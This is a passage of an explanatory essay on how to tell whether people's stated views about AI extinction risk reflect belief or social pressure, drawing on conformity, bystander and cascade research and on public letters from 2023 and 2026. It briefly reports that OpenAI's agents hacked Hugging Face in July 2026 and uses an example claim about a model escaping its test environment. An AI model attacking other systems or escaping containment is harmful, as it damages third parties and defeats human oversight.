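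Researchers can use the same design to look for concealment in the other direction. Among people who work on preventing AI disasters, the sensitive statement could be "The probability that AI will cause human extinction this century is below 1%." If the list results implied that 30% accept it while only 10% say so openly, one possible explanation would be fear of looking complacent. But many of the most interesting groups to study this way are too small for the method. An organisation with 80 employees could put only 40 in each group, and the standard error would be 22 percentage points, which is larger than the gap in either example.

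## Finding out what each belief earns or costs

What Ruth and Daniel gain or lose by their beliefs depends on who is listening. An observer therefore has to work it out separately for each person's circles, the groups of people whose respect that person would mind losing.

### Mapping a circle

A person's circle is usually smaller than their profession. Daniel's consists of perhaps six senior engineers and the manager who decides promotions, and the opinions of other programmers hardly affect him. The best evidence of what his circle rewards is a particular occasion when someone gained or lost by expressing a view on AI, and an observer who knows of no such occasion is guessing. For example, the engineers may have nicknamed a worried colleague after a film robot, or asked another to lead a project after he gave a sceptical talk.

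It helps to list the rewards for accepting a claim separately from the rewards for rejecting it, because a social circle can punish both. Ruth's friends might think her thoughtless if she put the chance of extinction at 0.1% and unhinged if she put it at 99%.

A circle may also reward people for one part of the claim and punish them for another. The journalist Jasmine Sun has spent time among AI researchers and founders in San Francisco and interviewed many of them off the record. In June 2026 she told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a podcast interview that "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. By her account, people use it against those who want to slow AI down or regulate it. Meanwhile, founders win admiration with slogans about replacing all human labour, which make sense only if AI becomes extremely capable. People in this circle can therefore gain respect by saying that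 AI will be extremely capable, but lose it by saying that AI should be slowed or regulated. An investor who privately put the risk of extinction at 10% could probably keep his standing as long as he opposed a pause.

Most people belong to more than one social circle. Suppose Daniel plays in a band with two people who are terrified of AI. He might laugh about extinction at work and sound troubled at rehearsals. Mapping both circles would explain why he talks differently in each, but not which version he believes.

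### What six circles reward

Researchers have hardly studied what these circles reward, so most of the evidence comes from interviews and opinion pieces.

Employees of AI companies seem free to worry in private. Sun asked researchers at the leading companies what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, and almost all said they had no idea, because they expected AI to eliminate many jobs. She thinks the "doomer" label mainly affects young people choosing a career, who may avoid safety work because it seems timid. She adds that technical safety research has suffered less, partly because AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have raised the alarm. An employee who studies how to control AI systems therefore has some protection from the label, unlike a colleague who wants to stop building them.

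Sun's remarks cover founders better than investors. All-In is a podcast hosted by technology investors. Robert Wright and Liron Shapira, who discuss AI news together on another podcast, call it an echo chamber. Both disagree with its hosts about AI, so their criticism is weak evidence of how investors treat one another.

AI ethics scholars, who study harms such as biased decisions by AI systems, often complain that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three experiments with 10,800 participants, who read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Participants were much more concerned about the present harms, and reading about catastrophe did not distract them from those harms. The result weakens the complaint, but the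 experiments did not test whether ethics scholars think less of a colleague who fears extinction. A commentary in the science magazine Undark argues that public fixation on extinction would benefit industry insiders. Scholars who share that view might think less of such a colleague because she could seem to be helping the companies she criticises.

Public intellectuals can find an audience whether they warn of AI doom or dismiss it. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an essay from April 2026, argues that the public's appetite for technological apocalypses far exceeds the number that happen. After the First World War, according to the essay, nearly every Western pundit worried that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. But an essay that treats AI doom as the latest in a long series of such fears also appeals to readers, because it lets them feel they have seen through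 a panic. Dismissing the risk can also draw a public challenge. The blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a debate on AI doom with money at stake, and Pinker declined in an open letter that called such debates a "spectator sport".

The natural assumption that fear of AI earns respect in AI safety and effective altruist groups is largely untested. There is some testimony that voicing this fear can draw criticism. The essay about crying wolf, on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet, notes that critics would gladly seize on a failed warning about an early chatbot, though the essay's author knows of no one who gave one.

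In the table, "anecdote" marks an entry based on interviews, commentary or individual cases, and "guess" marks one inferred only from the circle's aims.

| Circle | Accepting existential risk | Rejecting existential risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning academics | Costs: criticism for raising an unlikely danger (researchers report fearing this) | Earns: a name for rigour (anecdote) | Caviola and colleagues; *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* |
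| Employees of AI companies | Earns: support from worried colleagues (anecdote). Costs: the label "doomer" for those who want to slow down (anecdote) | Earns: a name as a serious builder (anecdote) | Klainerman on the Coxon case; Qureshi |
| Founders and investors | Costs: a name as a pessimist who lacks drive (anecdote) | Earns: admiration for bold products (anecdote) | Qureshi |
| AI safety and effective altruist groups | Earns: respect and membership (guess). Costs: blame for a false alarm (anecdote) | Costs: looking complacent (guess) | worldspiritsockpuppet |
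| AI ethics scholars | Costs: the charge of distracting from present harms or serving the industry (anecdote) | Earns: a name for defending people whom AI already harms (guess) | Hoes and Gilardi; Undark |
| Public intellectuals | Earns: an audience (anecdote) | Earns: a name for perspective (guess). Costs: public challenges (anecdote) | Palladium; Shapira |

Only one entry comes from a systematic study, which measured what researchers fear rather than what happens to them. The other entries are best treated as suggestions about what to look for in a particular circle.

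### How the belief's standing has changed

A map of rewards also needs a date. If Ruth had held the same credence since 2012, she would have met several different receptions.

Before 2014, the extinction claim was a fringe view. Müller and Bostrom, who surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013, noted that some people considered the danger science fiction. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a wider public in 2014, and some leading researchers ridiculed it. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

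The ridicule lasted for years. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) lists many dismissive articles in its references. One, from 2018, suggested that people worried about an AI takeover were making "unscientific assumptions". According to the headline of another, Google's head of AI thought scare stories about superintelligence were stupid.

That survey appeared in March 2023, just before the belief became respectable. In May, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A scientist who shared the fear could now cite two of the most eminent people in the field. But contempt for the belief persisted. The commentary in Undark called the risk low and suggested that market forces had helped to motivate the signatories.

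In 2025 the belief became unfashionable again among some officials and founders. In February the US vice-president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Mechanize launched that year, as did Cluely, whose slogan was "cheat on everything". They are Sun's two examples of companies that gained attention by sounding reckless.

When Sun visited Washington in February 2026, policymakers still thought of AI systems as "stochastic parrots", programs that repeat patterns in text without understanding them. By her next visit, in March, they were looking for ideas because voters had started to worry.

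The change became much more visible after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and Coxon resigned in September. Around the start of October, Shapira observed that Coxon's warning had reached the floor of Congress within weeks and that even Republicans were making gestures towards safety. President Trump had held a summit with the heads of AI companies, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Wright doubted that either step would achieve much and guessed that the investigation was meant to give Republican candidates something to point to before the election.

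Both men have long argued that AI is dangerous, and Shapira hosts a podcast called Doom Debates, so they may be quick to see their side winning. But even if Wright is right about the politicians' motives, the episode is evidence of a change in standing. Politicians make gestures towards a fear when they think that voters share it. (Party loyalty also affects what officials say about AI, which makes their statements a poor guide to what they believe.)

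Knowing when someone changed their mind helps in judging their motives. Someone who became worried in 2012 had little status to gain from it in most professions, although a small circle of friends might have admired it. The attack on Hugging Face provided evidence about AI agents and also made worry respectable, so someone who became worried in August 2026 might have learned something from the attack or might have been following the crowd. Vance's speech contained no new evidence about whether people can control AI systems, so anyone who came to think extinction less likely because of it was responding to the belief's status.

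### Looking clever, harsh or hard to fool

Psychologists have tested some of the impressions people make by being negative or suspicious. The best-known experiment is Teresa Amabile's *Brilliant but Cruel* (1983). According to The Dish (2014), she showed 55 students excerpts from two New York Times book reviews by the same critic. She had removed the critic's name and reworded each review into a positive and a negative version. The students thought the negative reviewer was more intelligent and competent, but also crueller and less warm.

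Amabile's abstract, which *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent* reproduces, reports that the negative reviewers seemed more intelligent even when independent judges rated the positive review higher in quality and force. This rules out the explanation that the negative reviews were simply better. People may also use harshness to impress. *The cruelty incentive* (2023) describes an earlier study in which participants became more critical when they believed their audience had higher status than they did.

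Amabile's students were judging book critics, and both sides of the AI debate criticise. An engineer can be harsh about an argument for doom, and a safety researcher can be just as harsh about a company's plan to control its systems. If harshness impresses people, it can help either of them, so the wish to look clever may not explain why Daniel's engineers scoff at AI risk in particular.

Cynicism works in a similar way. In *The cynical genius illusion*, Stavrova and Ehlebracht (2019) define it as the belief that self-interest motivates everything people do. They asked 195 people recruited online to choose between a cynical and an idealistic person for various tasks. For intellectual tasks and abilities, such as solving a maths problem, participants chose the cynic 70% of the time on average. For social tasks, such as cheering up a lovesick teenager, they chose the cynic only 6% of the time.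 Participants who were not cynical themselves made much the same choices.

Stavrova and Ehlebracht wondered whether "idealistic" had made the other person sound naive, so in their next study they replaced it with "positive". They also removed the social tasks. Participants now chose the cynic only 56% of the time. Because both changes were made at once, the researchers could not tell how much of the drop was due to the new word. Still, part of the original preference for cynics may have been a dislike of naivety. In later studies, 137 German students chose the cynic for 62% of the intellectual tasks, and 152 British adults thought that the ideal person for such tasks would be 56% cynical.

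Among 9,197 German adults, those who scored higher on tests of reasoning, reading, maths and similar skills tended to be less cynical, contrary to the belief that cynics are cleverer. The correlation was modest (−0.25), so many high scorers were still cynical, but the relationship remained after the researchers allowed for education, age, income and personality. In data from 30 countries, more competent people tended to be cynical only where their surroundings justified it, for example where corruption was common, while less competent people tended to be cynical everywhere.

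People on both sides of the AI debate can be cynical too. Some who dismiss the extinction claim say researchers invented the danger to attract funding, and some who accept it say executives are hiding the danger to protect their profits. Either remark may make the speaker look shrewd, whether or not it is true.

People also dislike being fooled. In *Feeling Duped* (2007), the psychologists Kathleen Vohs, Roy Baumeister and Jason Chin proposed a theory of the unpleasant feeling people have when they've been exploited partly through their own decisions, mainly in business dealings. They call the wish to avoid being a sucker "sugrophobia" and hold that it is much stronger in some people than in others. Highly sugrophobic people examine every offer for a trick, while people at the other extreme may not notice when someone has cheated them.

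Vohs told *Popular Science*, in *The sucker's dilemma*, that people who feel duped see their own part in what happened. Others may blame them too. *The Sucker Norm*, a research review, describes suckers as receiving as much scorn as pity, because they seem naive or stupid for accepting a bad deal. This could explain some of Daniel's caution if he suspects that warnings about AI are disguised advertising, and could equally explain some of Ruth's if she suspects that a company's assurances are meant to keep regulators away. An observer can't predict which belief someone afraid of being duped will favour without knowing whom they suspect of duping them.

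None of this work on harshness, cynicism or being duped concerned AI risk. The closest evidence comes from Caviola and colleagues, who asked 500 authors from leading machine-learning conferences to imagine warning society about two AI risks, one severe but unlikely and the other smaller but likely. Respondents were told that the two were equally important to prepare for. They worried more about criticism for warning of the severe but unlikely risk, with an average rating of 3.56 against 2.96 for the smaller, likely one.

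Such fears have some basis. In another of their experiments, judges and lawyers thought a warning less justified when the danger did not occur, even though the person who gave it could not have known that it wouldn't. In a further experiment, when a warning did not come true, people trusted the person who gave it more, and blamed them less, if that person had said how likely the danger was. Ruth may therefore risk less by saying "about 8%" than by saying that AI is going to kill everyone.

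These experiments measured reactions to warnings, but not what people gain socially by dismissing one. A direct test would give engineers, safety researchers and others the same short description of a person. Half of the participants would also read that the person accepts the extinction claim, and the other half that the person rejects it. Each participant would rate how intelligent and how naive the person seemed. Opposite ratings from Daniel's engineers and Ruth's friends would be much better evidence of what each circle rewards than most of the entries in the table.

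### Keeping money apart from status

Money and status often reward the same belief. A founder who promises to automate all work may please both his investors and his friends, so we can't tell from the promise whose approval he wants. The same problem arises when someone changes course. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, backed out of a second $25 million donation to a political fund that supports the AI industry, according to a New York Times headline that Shapira lists. He had reason to back out both to keep the money and to avoid public criticism, so the decision doesn't show which of these mattered to him, or whether either did.

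Coxon's resignation is more informative because money and status gave him opposite incentives. Leaving Anthropic cost him his salary, but his warning won him a huge audience and the support of some of his former colleagues. The case counts against a purely financial explanation of what he said, because if people believed whatever paid them best, we would expect him to have stayed and kept quiet.

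Money can also influence what people do without changing what they believe. Some of the researchers Sun interviewed feared that AI would create a "permanent underclass" and wanted to secure their future by helping to build the technology. They had a financial reason to continue but still did not believe the work was safe.

The economist Tyler Cowen has proposed using money to test sincerity, by asking why people who expect AI to cause disaster don't bet against the stock market. One difficulty is that nobody would be left to collect the winnings from a bet on extinction. Also, by Shapira's calculation, shares are worth roughly their current price, about 20 times expected annual earnings, even to someone who expects doom. If he is right, a worried person has no reason to sell.

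To separate the influence of status from that of money, an observer can look for people exposed to only one. A retired professor with a fixed pension may still care what her old colleagues think of her views on AI. A dentist with his savings in AI companies has money at stake, but his friends may never discuss the subject. If the professor's views follow her colleagues' and the dentist's don't follow his investments, status is probably the stronger influence, at least on people like them.

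### The sign-flip test

Anyone who has identified the rewards for each belief in this way can make almost any belief about AI look self-serving. For example, people on an internet forum discussed a survey in which skilled forecasters gave lower estimates of AI risk than AI safety experts did. One participant suggested that the experts had an incentive to give high estimates because their jobs and status depended on the risk being high.

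Another participant objected that the same kind of explanation would work in reverse. AI developers benefit from playing the risk down, since they make more money and enjoy more respect if the public thinks they are building something wonderful. The objector called the original explanation bad because it was so easy to vary. One could reverse its direction, or replace AI with nuclear war or climate change and leave the rest of the argument unchanged. The objector still thought motivated reasoning might explain part of the gap, but wanted more evidence.

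This suggests a sign-flip test. If the same motive story explains the opposite belief equally well, it explains neither. Evidence supports a story only if it is more probable when the story is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio. If a wish for status could just as easily lead a person to accept the extinction claim as to reject it, then learning that she accepts it gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and the observer should be exactly as suspicious as before.

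A story that fails the test may still be true. Safety researchers could be exaggerating the risk while developers play it down, since the two groups have different rewards. Failing the test means only that the belief itself is not evidence of the motive.

Researchers who want to help their field might dismiss AI risk to keep regulators away, or proclaim it to make the field seem important, which is close to what the Undark commentary suspects. So a wish to protect the field doesn't by itself explain why researchers would dismiss the risk rather than proclaim it. Field attributes much of the disagreement to unfamiliarity with AI safety, a rival explanation that doesn't involve motives.

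Better evidence would come from researchers who know the same amount about AI safety but have different amounts to lose. Suppose a government proposes to restrict research on the largest AI models and leave small medical models alone. If researchers on large models then become more dismissive of extinction while equally well-informed researchers on medical models don't change their minds, that would be evidence for the protective story, because its reverse doesn't predict this difference. Following the same people over time matters because a single comparison might show only that people who were already unworried had chosen to work on large models.

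The claim that safety researchers exaggerate the risk to feel important fails too. People who want to be taken seriously might exaggerate a danger, but they might also understate it to avoid looking like cranks, as the essay about crying wolf suggests some do. Worried people also tend to choose safety work, which makes high estimates from safety researchers even less informative. Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that selection could also lower the average estimate among forecasters, since those who became worried may have left for safety research.

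Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a safety researcher inflates her estimates, and the researcher announces that the probability of extinction is 20%. If an honest worried person would be just as likely to say so, the chance that she is inflating stays at 20%. The observer then learns that she answered 5% when asked the same question anonymously that week. If 30% of people who inflate would show such a gap, but 5% of people who don't, the likelihood ratio is 0.30/0.05 = 6. The odds that she is inflating rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%.

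The same calculation works for a sceptic who says 0.1% on stage and 5% anonymously. In both cases the gap is evidence that the person adjusts the number in public, but it doesn't show why. To support the claim that the safety researcher does it "to feel important", the observer would also need to find that the researcher gives higher numbers to audiences that admire alarm and lower numbers to audiences that laugh at it.

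## Recognising silence and conformity in a group

When everyone in a group says the same thing about AI risk, an outsider can't tell whether everyone believes it. Some members may disagree but keep quiet, and others may never have weighed the evidence because the people who spoke before them seemed sure. Knowing what the group rewards doesn't show whether members believe what they say, since people often sincerely believe what their friends like to hear. Psychologists have studied this problem with much simpler questions, such as whether a room is on fire and which of two lines is longer.

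### The smoke experiment

In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) piped smoke through a vent into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those who sat with two actors told to seem unconcerned, only 10% reported it. When students sat in groups of three with no actors, someone reported the smoke in three of the eight groups.

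If each student in a group had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, the chance that none of the three would report it would have been 0.25³, or 1.6%. About 98% of the groups should therefore have reported it, but only 38% did. Part of the delay arose because students in groups were slower to notice the smoke. According to the textbook publisher Lumen Learning, it took more than 20 seconds on average before anyone in a group noticed it, whereas students alone typically took less than five. But the smoke kept filling the room for minutes afterwards, so the groups still had time to report it.

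The students who stayed put said they had decided it wasn't a fire, not that they had been afraid of looking foolish. Many took the smoke for steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little or no attention to the other people in the room. They were either unaware of the others' influence or unwilling to admit it, so asking Daniel whether the senior engineers have affected his view of AI would probably tell us little.

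Apart from embarrassment, informational influence might explain the result, because a student who sees two people ignore the smoke has some reason to think it harmless. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes a companion experiment in which students overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed that only they could hear it, and others that one or four other people could hear it too. Students were slower to get help when they thought others were listening, even though nobody could see what they did. Darley and Latané concluded that each student felt less responsible when someone else might act. An employee of an AI company who says nothing about a danger may likewise assume that the safety team is dealing with it.

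### Lines and political opinions

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students which of three lines was as long as a reference line, after several actors had all named the same wrong one. The task was hard to get wrong alone. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 subjects gave the wrong answer in 36.8% of such trials, and that 44 close replications averaged 25%. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how psychologists present their findings, puts Asch's figure at about 32% and criticises textbooks for neglecting the 68% of answers that were independent. About three-quarters of the subjects went along with the actors at least once. The critique adds that some of them may have doubted what they saw.

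Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with students at the University of Bern. Each student sat with five actors and judged ten sets of lines, and in six of the ten the actors agreed on a wrong answer. The students gave a wrong answer in 33% of those trials, though they made almost no mistakes when the actors were right. Another group of students was paid one Swiss franc per correct answer on the same task, and their error rate was 25%. A franc is a small reward, and a larger one might have reduced the errors further.

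Paying people to be accurate doesn't always make them more independent. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier study, with only 90 participants, in which a reward roughly halved conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. If that result is reliable, people rely more on others when they badly want the right answer but can't work it out. Most people can't work out whether the extinction claim is true, so believing the stakes are high may make them conform more to their group.

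The students in Bern also answered five questions about politics. For each question, some heard all the actors say yes and others heard them all say no. When the actors said trade unions should have more power, 72% of the students said so too, compared with 29% of the students who heard the actors say no. The average difference over the five questions was 38 percentage points. Every student heard the actors before answering, so we don't know what the students would have said alone. If the two versions had equal effects in opposite directions, each moved opinion by about 19 points.

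These political questions resemble claims about AI risk more than the lines do, because they can't be settled by measuring and many of the students had probably given them little thought. The students didn't know the actors. People might conform more among friends, whose opinion of them matters, or they might feel safer disagreeing with friends than with strangers. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* lists a replication from Bosnia and Herzegovina in which students conformed more when the majority came from their own group.

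Neither intelligence nor self-esteem clearly protected the Bern students from conforming. Only openness to experience was associated with greater independence, and Franzen and Mader want that result replicated before anyone relies on it. So we can't assume that Daniel's engineers or Ruth's friends thought for themselves just because they are clever.

### Yudkowsky's argument about fire alarms

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on existential risk from AI, applied the smoke experiment to AI in 2017. He thinks the students in groups tried to look calm while checking how the others were reacting, and that each mistook the others' apparent calm for real calm.

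Yudkowsky then argues that smoke coming from under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm is, because most alarms are false. Yet people who hesitate when they see smoke will leave when they hear the alarm. If they had hesitated because they doubted the danger, they should hesitate more at the alarm. He concludes that people who see the smoke are afraid of looking foolish and mistake that fear for uncertainty about the fire. The alarm removes the fear by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

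Yudkowsky compares people's response to AI to sitting in a smoke-filled room, waiting for an alarm that will never sound. He argues that experts have often failed to foresee a technology even when they were about to build it themselves. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1939, Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. People can also find a reassuring interpretation of each advance in AI. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they learned that chess required less general intelligence than they had thought. Yudkowsky concludes that people will be able to dispute every sign short of AGI itself, so anyone who waits until it is respectable to worry will wait too long.

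Yudkowsky also suspects that people confidently say AGI is far off out of social habit. At a conference where eminent researchers agreed that it was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. He thinks they had been saying what the audience approved of, and only tried to make a prediction when he asked for one. But people who are unsure about the next two years can still have good reasons to think that something very difficult is decades away, so the silence is weaker evidence than he suggests.

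### Grace's reply

Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepted that people often react too little to danger when others are present, but she disputed the account of fire alarms. Grace (2021) describes a filmed repetition of the smoke experiment with a smoke alarm also ringing. The person sitting alone got up to investigate, while the person surrounded by actors stayed in the room. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for instructions, then left quickly when a warden in a vest told them to. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

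If alarms often fail, Yudkowsky's comparison is much weaker, because it depends on people responding more readily to the alarm than to the smoke. Common knowledge also requires each person to be sure that the others understand the alarm in the same way, and someone who has seen people ignore alarms can't be sure of that. Grace thinks alarms work mostly by waking people who are asleep, making an unbearable noise and, in schools and dormitories, having an authority insist that everyone leave. They also give a nervous person a way to justify leaving without relying on their own judgement.

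Grace thinks concern about a danger normally grows in small steps. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another person says yes, and a third goes to look. Each person who takes the danger seriously makes it less embarrassing for the next person to do so. She gives the damage to the ozone layer as an example. A few scientists worried about it and investigated, and the US National Academy of Sciences reported in 1976 that the evidence strongly supported them. Bans on the chemicals responsible followed, without any single event that removed everyone's embarrassment at once.

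Grace also questions whether shame about fear explains the experiments. She expects that people filling in a questionnaire in a group would also find it hard to get up if hundred-dollar bills were falling past the window, though getting up wouldn't make them look frightened. People may dislike doing anything conspicuous, or they may feel that walking out is a request for the others to follow, which would be humiliating if nobody did. To tell these explanations apart, she suggests that the person who leaves could say, "I'm just an unreasonably cautious person." This should make leaving harder if people are ashamed of fear, and easier if they are afraid of seeming to give orders. Grace guesses that it would be easier, but nobody seems to have run the experiment.

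She also raises the possibility that the group is right and the lone individual is too jumpy. The smoke was in fact harmless. People in a group can notice more between them than one person can, and they can stop each other from fleeing something harmless, such as steam. Overall, though, she thinks there is somewhat more social pressure against showing fear than for showing it.

### What happened between 2023 and 2026

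The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed in May 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. ChatGPT had impressed the public six months earlier, but no AI system had just caused a disaster. The change came mainly from respected people speaking up, which is how Grace expected concern to spread. In 2025 some officials and founders made safety unfashionable again, which also fits her account, since she had noted that concern about Covid rose and fell in waves.

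The events of July 2026 looked more like an alarm. OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, and about a week later more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that AI development might accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace it. Metz and Ghaffary report in Bloomberg (*More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*) that employees had been circulating the letter before they published it, so it is unclear how much of the support was a response to the attack.

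Yudkowsky was right that such an event would leave room for argument. Klainerman wrote his essay after the attack and still rejects the idea of runaway improvement. A person can accept every fact about Hugging Face and still deny that extinction is likely to follow.

Yudkowsky's prediction about embarrassment has been less accurate. He expected that the heads of major research groups would still be writing articles against the fear of extinction even when AGI lacked only its last piece. By the afternoon of the letter's release, its signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence laboratory. The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*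 (2026). It had taken several events over three years before people at the top of the industry could express alarm without losing their standing.

This doesn't refute his main warning, that action would come too late. Grace shares some of that worry. She wrote in 2021 that society would probably coordinate on AI at some point, but that she suspected it would be too late to help.

### Three causes of agreement

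Suppose all forty people in a department dismiss the extinction claim whenever it comes up. This could have come about in at least three ways, even if their evidence doesn't support unanimity.

One possibility is pluralistic ignorance, in which many of the forty people in the department privately accept the claim but wrongly think that hardly anyone else does. Another is normative conformity, in which, for example, five people accept the claim, know they are outnumbered, and keep quiet to avoid ridicule. A third is an information cascade, in which people rationally copy earlier choices and so stop adding their own evidence. All forty would then mean what they say, but their agreement may rest on what two or three of them once saw.

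The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the standard model of cascades in 1992. Suppose an AI risk claim, such as "this model can break out of its test environment," starts out equally likely to be true or false. Each employee privately examines some evidence, which points to the right answer 70% of the time. They then announce their verdicts one after another. Everyone hears the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them, and anyone who finds the two sides equally strong tosses a coin.

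Anna goes first and says what her evidence indicates. Ben can work out from her verdict what she saw. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he repeats her verdict. If it conflicts, the two cancel out and he tosses a coin. Assume that the claim is in fact true. The possible results are:

- Both say it is true: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 59.5%.
- Both say it is false: 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 19.5%.
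- They disagree: 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 21%.

Chloe speaks next. Suppose Anna and Ben have both said the claim is true, but her own evidence is against it. Their two verdicts are about 3.05 times (59.5/19.5) as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Her own evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.43 (0.3/0.7). Multiplying the two ratios gives 1.31, so her credence in the claim is about 57% and she says it is true. She would have said the same if her evidence had supported the claim. The next employee therefore learns nothing from Chloe's verdict and is in the same position she was, as is everyone after that.

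If Anna and Ben had both been wrong, everyone after them would have repeated their mistake. After two people there is a 79% chance that a cascade has started, and about a quarter of these cascades (19.5/79) are wrong. When Anna and Ben disagree, their evidence cancels out and Chloe begins again as Anna did, so the proportion of wrong cascades is the same however late a cascade starts. A unanimous company of 500 people would be right about 75% of the time, barely better than Anna alone. If just eleven employees had shown each other their evidence and gone with the majority of it, they would have been right 92% of the time.

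Cascades are also fragile. Suppose someone publishes one new piece of evidence against the claim, no stronger than what each employee has already seen. If Chloe's own evidence is also against the claim, her credence now falls to about 36%, so she would say the claim is false. An employee with favourable evidence would still say it is true, so the verdicts would be informative again.

Real employees explain their reasons, change their minds and speak in no fixed order, which makes cascades less likely. The model fits best where people see others' conclusions but not their reasoning, as with a list of signatures or a senior colleague's joke.

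### Telling them apart

An anonymous survey can help distinguish these causes if it asks people what they think, what they guess their colleagues think, and what they would conclude if they didn't know anyone else's opinion. The table shows the answers to expect from a department that publicly dismisses the claim.

| Cause | Private credence | Guess about colleagues | What should change what people say |
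|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralistic ignorance | Many accept the claim | Far too low | Publishing the anonymous results |
| Normative conformity | Some accept the claim | Roughly right | Making it cheaper to disagree |
| Information cascade | Few accept the claim | Roughly right | New evidence, or learning how little the first speakers knew |

The third question matters most for recognising the cascade. If the forty employees really agree on the evidence, they should give similar answers when they set aside each other's opinions. In a cascade, their answers should vary, and many employees should say they had never looked into the evidence and had trusted others.

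If a survey isn't possible, an observer can compare what people say in groups of different sizes. Grace suspects that people raise an embarrassing worry with one person before they raise it with several. If Daniel's colleagues talk seriously about AI risk in pairs but joke about it in meetings, they are probably holding something back in the meetings. In a cascade, they would have no reason to talk differently in pairs than in meetings.

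None of these tests is reliable when social pressure has changed what people privately think. The students in the smoke experiment mostly said they had seen no fire, and if they were sincere, an anonymous survey would have found no hidden worry. Such a group would look like a cascade. One way to check is to tell its members that the people they followed had no special knowledge of the subject. Members who followed them for their knowledge should become less confident, while those who wanted their approval would not have that reason to.

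People can also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to what their peers think. In an earlier letter reported by The Hill, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, six of them anonymous, wrote that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns in public. A person silenced by a contract may not fear ridicule and may know how many colleagues agree. If contracts are the cause, people should speak more freely once a company releases them from the agreement, even if their colleagues' attitudes haven't changed.

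### Two public letters

A public letter can end pluralistic ignorance, because each signatory learns how many others agree. When the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023, it explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create common knowledge of how many experts took them seriously. In 2026 John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate.

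But a letter can also create pressure to sign. Once admired colleagues have signed, a missing name may look like disagreement, and someone who would never have written the letter may sign it to avoid explaining why they didn't. The list of signatories doesn't show who signed out of conviction and who signed under pressure.

Surveys from before and after the 2023 statement give some evidence of its effect. In 2021 Grace cited a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. The AI Impacts survey later in 2023 also found a median of 5%. The questions were worded differently and most researchers did not reply to either survey, so small changes could have gone unnoticed. Still, the median should have risen if the statement had persuaded much of the profession or frightened it into agreement.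 More probably, the statement made it easier to express a concern that many researchers already had.

That doesn't prove that pluralistic ignorance had kept them quiet. Proving it would require a survey from before May 2023 in which researchers underestimated how many of their colleagues shared the concern. Researchers with a credence of 5% might also have said little because they were busy with other things.

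We can't tell from a signature on the 2026 letter whether the signer accepts the extinction claim. The letter doesn't mention extinction, and it asks for the ability to slow AI development later, not for a slowdown now. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praises this wording because people could sign "without having to endorse a particular view of the risks we face". He also concludes that many of the employees are "terrified" of what might happen, but if the wording lets unworried people sign, the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many are worried.

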